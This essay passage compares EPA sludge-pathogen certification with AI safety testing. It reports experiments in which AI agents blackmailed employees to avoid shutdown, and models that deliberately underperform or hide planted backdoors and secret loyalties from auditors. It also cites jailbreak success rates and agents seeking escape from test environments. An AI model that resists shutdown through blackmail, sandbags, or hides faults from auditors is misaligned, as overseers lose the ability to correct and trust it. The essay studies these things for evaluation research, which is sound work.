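Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires stronger protections once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explained at the time that the same protections apply if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, so a model with inconclusive test results also needs them.

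The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger protections. Anthropic had not determined whether its next model, Claude Opus 4, needed them, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company could not rule this out. Anthropic released the model with the protections anyway, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers for weapons-related content. It did rule out the need for a still higher level of protection, and said it might relax the new measures if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

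This seems a sensible response to an inconclusive test. Anthropic only had to decide whether it could show that the model wasn't dangerous, not whether it actually was. Similarly, a plant that can't show its sludge is Class A may still be able to use it under the Class B limits.

By 2026 Anthropic had stopped trying to show that its strongest models were below CB-1, the lower of the two thresholds its system cards now use for chemical and biological weapons. According to the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones.

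In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic reached the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5. In September, it held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the existing biological safeguards on the general release.

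The policy changed during the year. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that a version adopted in February puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing risk overall. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also records a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Both changes make the verdicts harder to compare over time.

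The newest card, from November, covers Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. These were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model made pervasive errors of judgement and overestimated how new its ideas were, and concluded that it had not reached CB-2.

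This argument still rules out the danger by a missing step, but the step is now something like good scientific judgement, which is much harder to define than finding errors in a procedure. The exercise meets the ordering condition in one respect, because a team that could develop a new weapon could presumably also write a feasible plan. Low feasibility scores are therefore evidence against the danger. In other respects, the exercise may have been harder than the real project. The teams seem to have had 16 hours, while a real group could take months. The teams also reported significant operational problems, some of which came from the software around the model and could disappear with a better product.

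Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but he is not convinced that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance. He also complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have changed the verdict. That complaint is fair, since an operator testing sludge knows the limit for eggs before the laboratory starts counting.

Safety assurance now depends on safeguards for much of what ruling out capabilities used to provide. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. A certifier of Fable therefore has to know whether the safeguards work, because the underlying model can already do what the easier threshold describes.

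### Mild and strong temptation

Behaviour tests usually fail the ordering condition. A model that helps with fraud whenever someone asks will probably also help when it has more to gain, but one that refuses a blunt request may still help when the fraud is buried in a long task or when it would lose something by refusing. Good conduct under mild temptation is therefore weak evidence of good conduct under strong temptation.

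In principle, a tester could reverse the ordering by making the test more tempting than anything the model will meet in use. Some experiments attempt this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite one by Lynch and colleagues, who tested models from all the leading developers as agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. The users' requests were harmless, but the agents faced being shut down, and they blackmailed company employees in up to 96% of cases to avoid it. Good behaviour in such a test would be much better evidence of safety than a refusal in a chat.

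The difficulty is knowing which pressure on a model is stronger. An engineer can measure a compost heap's temperature, and 55°C is hotter than 45°C for every organism in it, but testers have no comparable scale for temptation. A model that accepts being shut down might still cheat to finish a task or lie to please a user, and testers can't easily say which of these pressures is the strongest.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, expresses the problem formally. Take two hypotheses about a model, that it is sound and that it is faulty. They are indistinguishable under a set of tests if both give every possible set of results D the same probability:

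P(D if the model is sound) = P(D if the model is faulty), for every D

The fraction in the odds formula is then exactly one, so a pass doesn't change the odds, and repeating the tests doesn't help. Santos-Grueiro is mainly concerned with models that respond to signs they are being tested, but the equation also holds for a model that doesn't respond to such signs and behaves badly in situations the testers never produced.

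The argument shows that a sound model will pass behaviour tests, but that passing them does not prove a model is sound. It does not show how common faulty models that pass are. A certifier might have good reasons to think they are rare, perhaps from knowing how the developer trained them. The certificate would then have to be based on those reasons, because the test results could not justify it.

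### Questions about behaviour

Many behaviour tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do, without tempting it to misbehave. One item that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young quote, from a test called TrustLLM, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe. A model is very unlikely to get this wrong by accident, and a badly behaved one could easily find the right answer.

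Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that anyone who infers safety from such answers assumes both that the answers carry over from a bare language model to the same model inside a scaffold and that behaviour in one real situation carries over to others. They concentrate on scaffolds, and find that a model inside one differs greatly from a bare model in what it receives, what it can do, how long it acts for and how it processes information.

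They illustrate the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it will be replaced and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. In the realistic version, the news is in an email about a software update, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office chat, and nobody mentions copying. The agent would have to notice the opportunity itself and work out a series of actions, each of which could look harmless on its own.

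Evidence from agents supports their case. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when they run as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training). Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that operate a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model, one with harmful tendencies, standard training based on human ratings. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

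Of these results, the last is the closest to a paired count of *E. coli* and eggs. The researchers applied one treatment and measured two faults, and only the fault that is easier to test for went away. But this is a single result, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary. Nobody yet knows how much models' behavior usually differs between chat and agent tasks, or how that gap changes with more training.

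Most safety benchmarks are easier to pass than the conversations they stand in for. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 143, or 68%, used isolated single-turn exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and scores one reply. Longer conversations are harder for a model to get through safely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Russinovich and colleagues, who broke GPT-4's safety training in 56% of attempts by gradually escalating a conversation. Doumbouya and colleagues later exceeded 80% on average within ten rounds, against models including GPT-4o. A certifier needs a test that is harder to pass than the conversations it stands in for.

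### How hard a benchmark is to pass

The scorer in a safety benchmark is usually another AI model with instructions for deciding whether a reply is unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from major AI companies' usage policies, and tested 13 openly available models with every combination of prompt set and scorer. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring.

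The differences were large. These are the results for one prompt set, which belongs to a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Share of replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | About 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A high score on a five-point policy scale | About 0.29 |
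| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 0.12 |

A developer could report that 97% or 12% of the same replies were unsafe, depending on the scorer. Faecal coliform counts avoid this problem because their definition includes the laboratory procedure. The definition of "unsafe reply" includes no scoring procedure, so readers can't tell how hard the test was to pass unless the certificate names the scorer.

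Across the whole experiment, a model's measured unsafe rate varied by a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scorer made the larger difference for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The benchmarks agreed well about the safest and least safe models. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, but one model adapted for finance ranged over nine of the 13 places. Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A certifier could reasonably treat fraud benchmarks as rough substitutes for one another, but not privacy benchmarks.

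The ordering condition also assumes that a single scale runs from easy tests to hard ones. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) checked this for the tendency to refuse harmful requests, probably the best candidate for a single scale, using results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's datasets could plausibly measure refusal. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, and the average pass rate was between 92 and 94%, so these datasets barely separated the models. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that they barely separate the top models.

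The remaining dataset, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%. Stewart and colleagues analysed how 81 models did on 398 of its prompts, using an equation from educational testing:

probability of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with different tendencies. If one value of θ per model explained all the results, passing the hard prompts would be evidence that the model would also pass easier ones on any subject, which is what a certifier wants to infer.

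Three separate scales predicted the results better than a single scale did. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. The best single-scale version had a log-loss of 0.322 (a standard measure of prediction error, where lower is better). A version with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258.

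Copyright was the clearest outlier, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, two scales still predicted better than one, but the gap was much smaller (0.278 against 0.293). In the three-scale version, refusing direct requests and refusing embedded ones correlated at 0.785. This is fairly encouraging, since it makes one kind of refusal a useful if imperfect guide to another.

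The 81 models were a convenience sample, many from the same few developers, and two AI judges scored the replies, so the exact numbers may not carry over elsewhere. The numbers also cover only replies to prompts. If measuring refusal on a single benchmark takes at least two scales, a certifier should not assume that one scale covers both refusal and a model's behavior as an unsupervised agent.

### The case for easy tests

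Easy tests are cheap and repeatable, so they allow some kinds of work that better tests don't. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could compare 25 combinations of prompts and scorers because each one cost little to run. Stewart and colleagues could look for a common scale because 81 models had answered the same prompts, and it would be impractical to run an exercise with teams of experts that many times. A developer can also run a fixed set of prompts on every version of a model and quickly find out if a change in training has made it worse.

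A failure is informative even when a pass isn't, because one reply that helps with a fraud reveals a fault. Santos-Grueiro accepts that behaviour tests detect concrete failures well and, with enough coverage, can establish bounds on behaviour under the conditions tested.

Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a structure for more than its expected load. This works if the test is milder than real use. But many benchmarks contain only harmful requests, which are a small share of what people ask. A model that fails on 5% of those prompts will probably fail in far fewer than 5% of its conversations. The failures still prove that the fault exists, but they don't set a minimum for how often users will encounter it.

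What a failure shows also depends on the scorer. In the worked example, failing the weak test was strong evidence of a fault because only 1% of sound models failed it. If a scorer rates 97% of replies unsafe, a failure is weak evidence, because sound models would fail nearly as often as faulty ones. Someone therefore has to read the flagged replies before treating them as proof of a fault. A strict scorer will flag few replies from a mostly well-behaved model, and confirming a fault can save the developer from running a harder test on a model that isn't ready for it.

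## Adding the hardest case on purpose

An egg count is the harder test in sanitation, but it means little if the raw sludge had no eggs. Raw American sludge now often has too few to measure, and EPA reports the same problem with viruses. The agency notes that this is good news for public health, but it makes new treatment processes harder to prove.

Spreading sludge without eggs poses no risk of worm infection. But the sludge had no eggs because few of the town's residents had worms, not because of the treatment. If people with worm infections move in later, the same process might let their eggs through, and the earlier tests would not have revealed that risk.

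In the 1990s, Chicago's sewage authority wanted EPA to recognise its treatment as equivalent to a "process to further reduce pathogens" (PFRP), the agency's name for a treatment that reliably produces Class A sludge. *How Chicago Obtained and Will Benefit from Site-Specific PFRP Certification* (Tata, Lue-Hing and colleagues, 2003) describes the effort. The authority ran its plants to a written set of operating rules for about four years, and every batch met the Class A limits, as did a further 166 samples taken between 1997 and 2001. But EPA's Pathogen Equivalency Committee doubted the laboratory methods and wanted proof that the process could cut *Ascaris* eggs by two log and enteric viruses by three. Chicago got a conditional two-year certificate only after validating its methods and demonstrating the reductions in another way.

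The committee had good reason to want more than four clean years, because the sludge entering the process may have contained few eggs to begin with. An older study of Chicago's sludge, *Parasite ova in anaerobically digested sludge*, found an average of 203 *Ascaris* eggs per 100 grams, or about two per gram. The Class A limit is one viable egg per four grams, or 0.25 per gram. Getting from two to 0.25 takes only a 0.9-log reduction. If the sludge was similar in the 1990s, a process that let one egg in nine survive would have met the limit on average, but the committee wanted one that let through no more than one in a hundred.

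### EPA's seeding procedure

The remedy is to add eggs, a practice engineers call seeding or spiking. A challenge test measures how much of a known quantity a treatment removes. EPA offers seeding as an option when raw sludge has fewer than 100 viable eggs or 1,000 plaque-forming units of virus per gram. The applicant must write a plan, which the committee reviews before data collection begins.

EPA recommends a small preliminary trial to find out how many eggs to add. The applicant should allow a generous margin, because some sludges are toxic to the organisms and the laboratory will not find every egg. Starting with too few eggs wastes the whole trial. The applicant also has to record where the eggs came from and how they were stored, and should check that they are alive just before adding them, because an egg that was already dead would look like one the treatment had killed.

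Next, the laboratory counts the eggs in the seeded sludge immediately before treatment. EPA does not accept an estimate based on the number of eggs added and the amount of sludge. Some eggs may stick to the equipment or die in the sludge before treatment starts, and a laboratory relying on an estimate would attribute those losses to the treatment.

The count itself needs a correction. According to EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan (QAPP)*, laboratories may recover as few as 10 to 30% of the eggs or viruses in a sample. To measure this, the laboratory adds a known number to a sample and calculates:

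recovery = (number found − number already there) ÷ number added

If four live eggs remain in a sample after treatment and the laboratory has a 10% chance of finding each one, it will miss all four about 66% of the time. With a 30% chance of finding each egg, it will still miss all four about 24% of the time.

EPA requires this check on both the untreated sludge and the finished product, because the share of eggs recovered depends on the material. If recovery were 30% before treatment and 10% afterwards, the count would fall by two-thirds even if every egg survived. Without a correction, this would add almost half a log to the apparent reduction.

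Dilution can also look like killing, because seeded sludge in a continuous-flow tank mixes with unseeded sludge, and the eggs per gram fall whether or not any die. EPA suggests adding a tracer, a substance that the treatment does not destroy. If eggs fall from 100 per gram to 0.5, the apparent reduction is 2.3 log. If the tracer's concentration has halved, dilution accounts for 0.3 log of that reduction and the treatment accounts for the other 2 log. Alternatively, the applicant can keep adding eggs for longer than sludge normally stays in the tank, and sample the output only after that normal stay has passed.

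### How much killing the limit requires

The applicant must meet the Class A density limits as well as the required log reductions. Which is harder depends on how many eggs there were at the start:

| Viable eggs per gram before treatment | Left after a two-log reduction | Reduction needed to reach 0.25 per gram |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.9 log |
| 25 | 0.25 | 2.0 log |
| 100 | 1 | 2.6 log |

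A two-log reduction from 100 eggs per gram leaves one per gram, which is four times the limit of 0.25. Reaching the limit takes log₁₀ (100 ÷ 0.25) = log₁₀ 400, or about 2.6 log. The same calculation applies to viruses. A three-log reduction from 1,000 per gram leaves one per gram, and reaching the limit takes about 3.6 log.

EPA's guidance is inconsistent about the threshold for seeding, which is 100 viable eggs per gram in the text but 100 per four grams, or 25 per gram, in the table of substitute organisms. A two-log reduction from the table's figure leaves one egg per four grams, which is exactly the limit, so the table may reflect the original reasoning. An applicant who seeds to 100 per gram meets both thresholds, but needs another 0.6 log beyond the two-log reduction if the same batch has to show both the reduction and the final density.

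### Laboratory eggs may be easier to kill

The method's main weakness is that the added eggs may be less resistant than naturally shed ones. Jensen and colleagues got the eggs for their Vietnamese latrine experiment by cutting open female worms from a Hanoi slaughterhouse and pressing the eggs out of the uterus. Eggs shed naturally pass through the host's gut and then spend time in a pigsty or latrine. The researchers think this exposure probably makes them more resistant, so the experiment probably underestimated how many eggs would survive in a real latrine.

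Nobody knows how much longer wild eggs survive than the eggs used in the trial. The trial eggs took 105 to 117 days to fall by two log, which left 1% alive. If wild eggs died at half that rate, they would fall by only one log in the same time, leaving 10% alive. A certifier could demand a bigger reduction to allow for this, but to demonstrate each extra log, a trial has to start with ten times as many eggs.

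Researchers rarely use eggs from faeces because collecting them is hard work and yields few. The Haitian compost study used eggs that local people had passed, but too few were alive at the start to measure a large reduction. Jensen and colleagues say researchers urgently need to find out how an egg's origin and stage of development affect its survival.

They also kept some eggs outside the heaps as controls, and only 63 to 70% of these survived. They adjusted their results to account for this. Otherwise, they would have counted roughly a third of the eggs as killed by the heaps when those eggs would have died anyway.

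### Planting a flaw in an AI model

A clean audit of an AI model is ambiguous in the same way as a clean egg count. Safety training may have removed a hidden fault, the auditors may have missed one, or the model may never have had one. To separate these possibilities, researchers train models to have a known fault. These models, usually called model organisms, can test a treatment, as seeded eggs test a composting process. They can also test a detection method, as eggs added to a laboratory sample test the count.

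The best-known test of a treatment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Then they applied the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against it. The planted behaviour survived, and adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more accurately, so they looked safer even though the behaviour remained.

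This result was important because it showed that a model could keep a dangerous habit after treatment meant to remove it. It did not show that models acquire such habits on their own, or that a habit that arose in another way would be as hard to remove.

To test whether a hidden objective could be detected, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, while the others could also inspect its internal workings and training data.

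The experiment was very small, with four teams and one model, but a later one supports the same conclusion. Taylor and colleagues found that prompts and replies alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform. A certifier who can see only prompts and replies should probably not put much weight on finding nothing.

### Detection rates in 2026

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because the players can't unlearn the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 flaws, including constant flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They made four models with each flaw, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it.

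Some models learned their flaw from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then ran every model through 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed the flaw more strongly than the original model did. Like EPA's count of the seeded sludge, this check establishes that there is something to find.

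The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It always had an ordinary chat with the suspect model, usually with one additional tool, and at the end it could make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
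| Messages the model wrote as if it were the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Replies with the first words already supplied, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Internal adjustments meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Petri's reports and the honesty adjustments made the agent perform worse. When given Petri's reports, the agent tended to look for the flaws that Petri is built to detect, and it asked fewer questions of its own. Under the honesty adjustments, models often falsely reported faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

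The right tool could make a particular flaw much easier to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat. When it had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to be from Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

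How the researchers planted and hid the flaw mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group had learned the flaw from documents, while the hardest had learned it from demonstrations and then had tougher training against confessing. The best tool overall, continuing raw text, worked in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group, but no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest.

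Suppose a certifier again starts with a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that sound models always pass. By the odds formula, a pass cuts that chance to about 3% if the audit catches 86.6% of faulty models, but only to about 16% if it catches 22.2%. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is more like the advanced models auditors will have to examine, so a certifier can't assume the higher catch rate.

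The experiment was also easier than a real audit in some respects. The agent knew there was a planted flaw, and it had ten guesses. All 56 models were faulty, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. A more capable agent might score higher, though, and the researchers expect that more work on the tools would raise the scores.

Other games from 2026 are no more encouraging. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five fixed auditing techniques found a planted loyalty only once the auditors knew whom the model served, even if they already knew what activated it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a game in which the flaw is planted in a piece of research. One researcher carried out honest and sabotaged runs of projects on ten questions from Redwood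 Research, an AI safety organisation. Auditors examined one record at a time without knowing which kind it was. Including honest runs is an improvement because it can reveal false accusations as well as missed sabotage.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Pig roundworm eggs from a slaughterhouse may be less hardy than wild ones, but they are still roundworm eggs, and a researcher could collect wild eggs and compare the two. It is much harder to compare hidden flaws added to AI models on purpose with those that arose by accident, because researchers can't examine an accidental flaw that nobody has found.

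*Three types of model organism*, a post on the subject, sorts planted-flaw models by purpose:

- *Worst-case* models make the problem as hard as possible for a safety method. Sleeper agents are an example.
- *Natural* models come from a plausible change to ordinary training. Researchers might train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, for instance, and find that it starts to misbehave more widely.
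- *Constructed* models are direct attempts to build the AI that people are worried about, such as one with explicit training to scheme. No developer would train a product this way. The post compares the work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study it.

A certifier would most want a worst-case model, because it could satisfy the ordering condition. If a method removes or detects a planted flaw that is harder than any real one, it should also work on the real ones. The post describes this as the hope behind the approach. One commenter replied that relying on this hope is a bad security mindset, and that planted-flaw models can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. The author answered that researchers need good reasons to believe the planted problem is harder, and shouldn't just hope that it is.

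The commenter is right that this can't be proof, but a seeded sludge trial doesn't prove anything about wild eggs either. EPA accepts such trials because seeded and wild eggs are similar enough for the result to count as evidence. The dispute over AI is about whether anyone has comparable grounds for saying that a planted flaw is at least as hard as a real one.

*AuditBench* shows how weak those grounds can be. The post lists it as a suite of worst-case models, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws arise more diffusely. The AuditBench models were trained narrowly, and earlier work by Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves a small, readable trace inside a model. The soft egg poses the same problem in sanitation testing.

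If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, poor results are more informative than good ones. An agent that misses most of the easy flaws will probably miss most of the hard ones too, but one that finds the easy flaws may still miss the hard ones. *Sleeper Agents* raises the opposite concern, because its flaws may be unusually hard to remove. The researchers built them to last, so safety training that fails on them might still work on milder flaws.

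The post suggests building the same kind of flaw in several independent ways. If the resulting models all behave alike, a model with a real flaw is more likely to behave that way too. Current audits do badly by that standard, since their average success rate varied from 51.3% to 22.2% across just two ways of planting a flaw and two ways of hiding it.

The training may also have planted something other than the intended flaw. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI lack the controls to support their claims. They trained a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and an automated scorer still rated 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.52% after training on crude toilet-related material. Some of the misbehaviour that researchers attribute to a harmful lesson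 might therefore come from unusual training of any kind.

The scoring also adds uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share rated misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They want the evidence to match the strength of each claim, but they do not dismiss the research. An easy improvement would be to train a second model in the same way on harmless material and subtract its failure rate from the first model's, much as Jensen and colleagues used their control eggs.

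### The danger of the test itself

EPA warns that adding live pathogens to a working treatment plant may be banned outright because of the health risk of an accidental release. Its committee recommends seeding at larger scales only if the applicant can do it safely and effectively. The applicant can instead seed eggs in the laboratory, count a hardy native organism such as *Clostridium perfringens* alongside them, and then use that organism to help show that the process works at full scale.

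Most planted flaws in AI have been fairly harmless by comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues released all their models to the public, which is reasonable when the flaws are things like flattery and the underlying model is already openly available. Releasing a highly capable model trained to sabotage its users would be reckless. Such a model would be a more realistic test, but also more dangerous for the same reason.

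An evaluation could be dangerous even without a planted flaw. Testers may want to give an AI agent real tools and an internet connection to see how it behaves in realistic work, and it could then do harm outside the test.

An engineer can contain seeded sludge by sealing the vessel, but an AI agent may look for a way out of its test environment, particularly when the test measures its hacking skills. Testers then have to contain the same abilities they are trying to measure. Cutting off the internet reduces the risk but makes the test less like the work many agents do.

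If an agent misbehaved during an evaluation in a way that nobody had planted, the incident could provide the wild flaw that auditing games lack. Researchers could give auditors the model without telling them about the incident, and see whether they predicted the misbehaviour. The sample would be biased towards flaws that were easy to notice, but researchers could start comparing planted flaws with wild ones.

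## Working out how many clean results a claim needs

Seeding makes sure the laboratory has eggs to find. If the laboratory then finds none alive, the certifier still has to work out what that result rules out. This depends on how much material the laboratory examined and how many live eggs its method would have missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

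(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above 3%, but a rate of 2% is still quite possible.

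A certifier who accepts less confidence needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying software that learned a task by trial and error, needs about 45 clean episodes to put the failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence it would need 59. A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs over 50% more trials to support the same claim.

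The bound is the highest rate that the data can't exclude, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, can make those decisions worse. But a best estimate needs an assumption about which rates were likely beforehand. After 1,000 clean trials, the estimate is 0.1% if all rates were assumed equally likely at the start, and 0.05% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption. The bound is 0.3% either way, which makes it the better number for a certificate that has to rule out rates above some limit.

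### Counting eggs

An egg count follows the same logic if the eggs are scattered at random through the material:

chance of finding no egg = e^(−eggs per gram × grams × share recovered)

At the Class A limit of 0.25 viable eggs per gram, a 4-gram sample of sludge contains one egg on average. Badekar and colleagues added known numbers of eggs to worm compost and recovered a median of 72%. At that rate, the laboratory finds an average of 0.72 eggs per sample, and sludge at the limit would look free of eggs in e^(−0.72), or 49%, of samples. For a 95% chance of finding at least one egg, the laboratory needs about 17 grams.

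Recovery also varies a lot. Naidoo and Archer (2024), in *The Effects of Technical Steps Used in Existing Sanitation Helminth Test Methods*, found that it depends on the type of sample, the washing solution and whether the laboratory washes under pressure. One detergent worked best for sludge and ammonium bicarbonate for soil. In the Haitian compost study, Berendes and colleagues measured 71.6% recovery, but in sterilised potting soil rather than compost. If recovery in a given compost were 10%, the low end of EPA's range, the 17 grams would become 120.

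The laboratory also puts only part of each prepared sample under the microscope. Berendes and colleagues examined about a tenth, and say that for most samples this prevented a direct comparison with the Class A limit. Badekar and colleagues tested their own method by adding 50 eggs to 10 grams of compost, five times the WHO limit, and found eggs in only five of eight attempts. With 100 eggs or more they found eggs in all eight, and they call detection at that level reliable. But by the exact formula, a method that succeeds in eight out of eight attempts could still miss up to 31% of such samples. This hardly matters for their own study, which found plenty of eggs, but it would matter to anyone using the method to declare compost clean.

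Jensen and colleagues buried bags of eggs in Vietnamese latrine waste and counted at least 100 eggs from each bag where they could. They treated no survivors among 100 as equivalent to 99% inactivation. One in 100 is the smallest share they could have seen, but if 3% of the eggs were alive, they would still find none in a count of 100 about 5% of the time. A count with no survivors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least about 97% of the eggs were inactivated. That bound drops to between 95 and 96% after adjusting for the roughly one-third of eggs that would have died outside the heaps anyway.

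Their overall conclusion is better supported than that. At every visit they examined two bags from each of five heaps, or about 1,000 eggs. If all of those were dead, the upper bound on the share of survivors would be 0.3%, and still under 0.5% after the adjustment. This calculation treats the five heaps as one and the eggs as independent. But eggs in the same bag share the same temperature and ammonia, so a hundred dead eggs from one bag are weak evidence about a cooler spot half a metre away.

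The rule also gives a lower bound when every egg tested is viable. Badekar and colleagues tested 20 eggs from each layer of their worm toilets, and all were viable. Viability in each layer was therefore probably above about 86%, since at that rate all 20 eggs would be viable only roughly 5% of the time (0.86^20). Finding those 20 eggs took around 50 microscope slides, so a much larger count would have been a lot of work. It wouldn't have changed the verdict, because even at 86% viability the compost would contain about 34 live eggs per gram.

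Sometimes the number examined determines whether a clean result supports a claim. In the newest Haitian bin, Berendes and colleagues found ten viable eggs among 575 from the cooler corners and none from the hot centre. The text of their paper gives the number of eggs from the centre as 361, but the table gives 161. If eggs survived equally well in both places, the chance of finding no viable eggs in the centre would be about 0.2% with 361 eggs and about 6% with 161, so only the larger number would make the difference hard to doubt.

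### Live eggs that look dead

All these calculations assume the laboratory can tell a live egg from a dead one. The usual test is to keep the eggs warm for several weeks and see whether larvae develop.

Berendes and colleagues began with EPA's method, which keeps the eggs in dilute sulphuric acid. They saw little development in one sample of untreated latrine waste over 28 days, so they moved half of the material to weak formalin. After another 28 days, about 40% of the eggs in formalin had begun to divide, and about 25% contained a larva that moved in response to light. Fewer than 1% of the eggs kept in acid for all 56 days had begun to divide. The team used formalin for the remaining samples. If they had kept using acid, they would have recorded almost all the eggs in untreated waste as dead.

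Counting more eggs doesn't correct this kind of error. If a test detects only a share s of the live eggs, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). In the Haitian sample, the acid test detected at most one live egg in 40. With a test that poor, finding no live eggs among 200 would be compatible with nearly 60% of them being alive.

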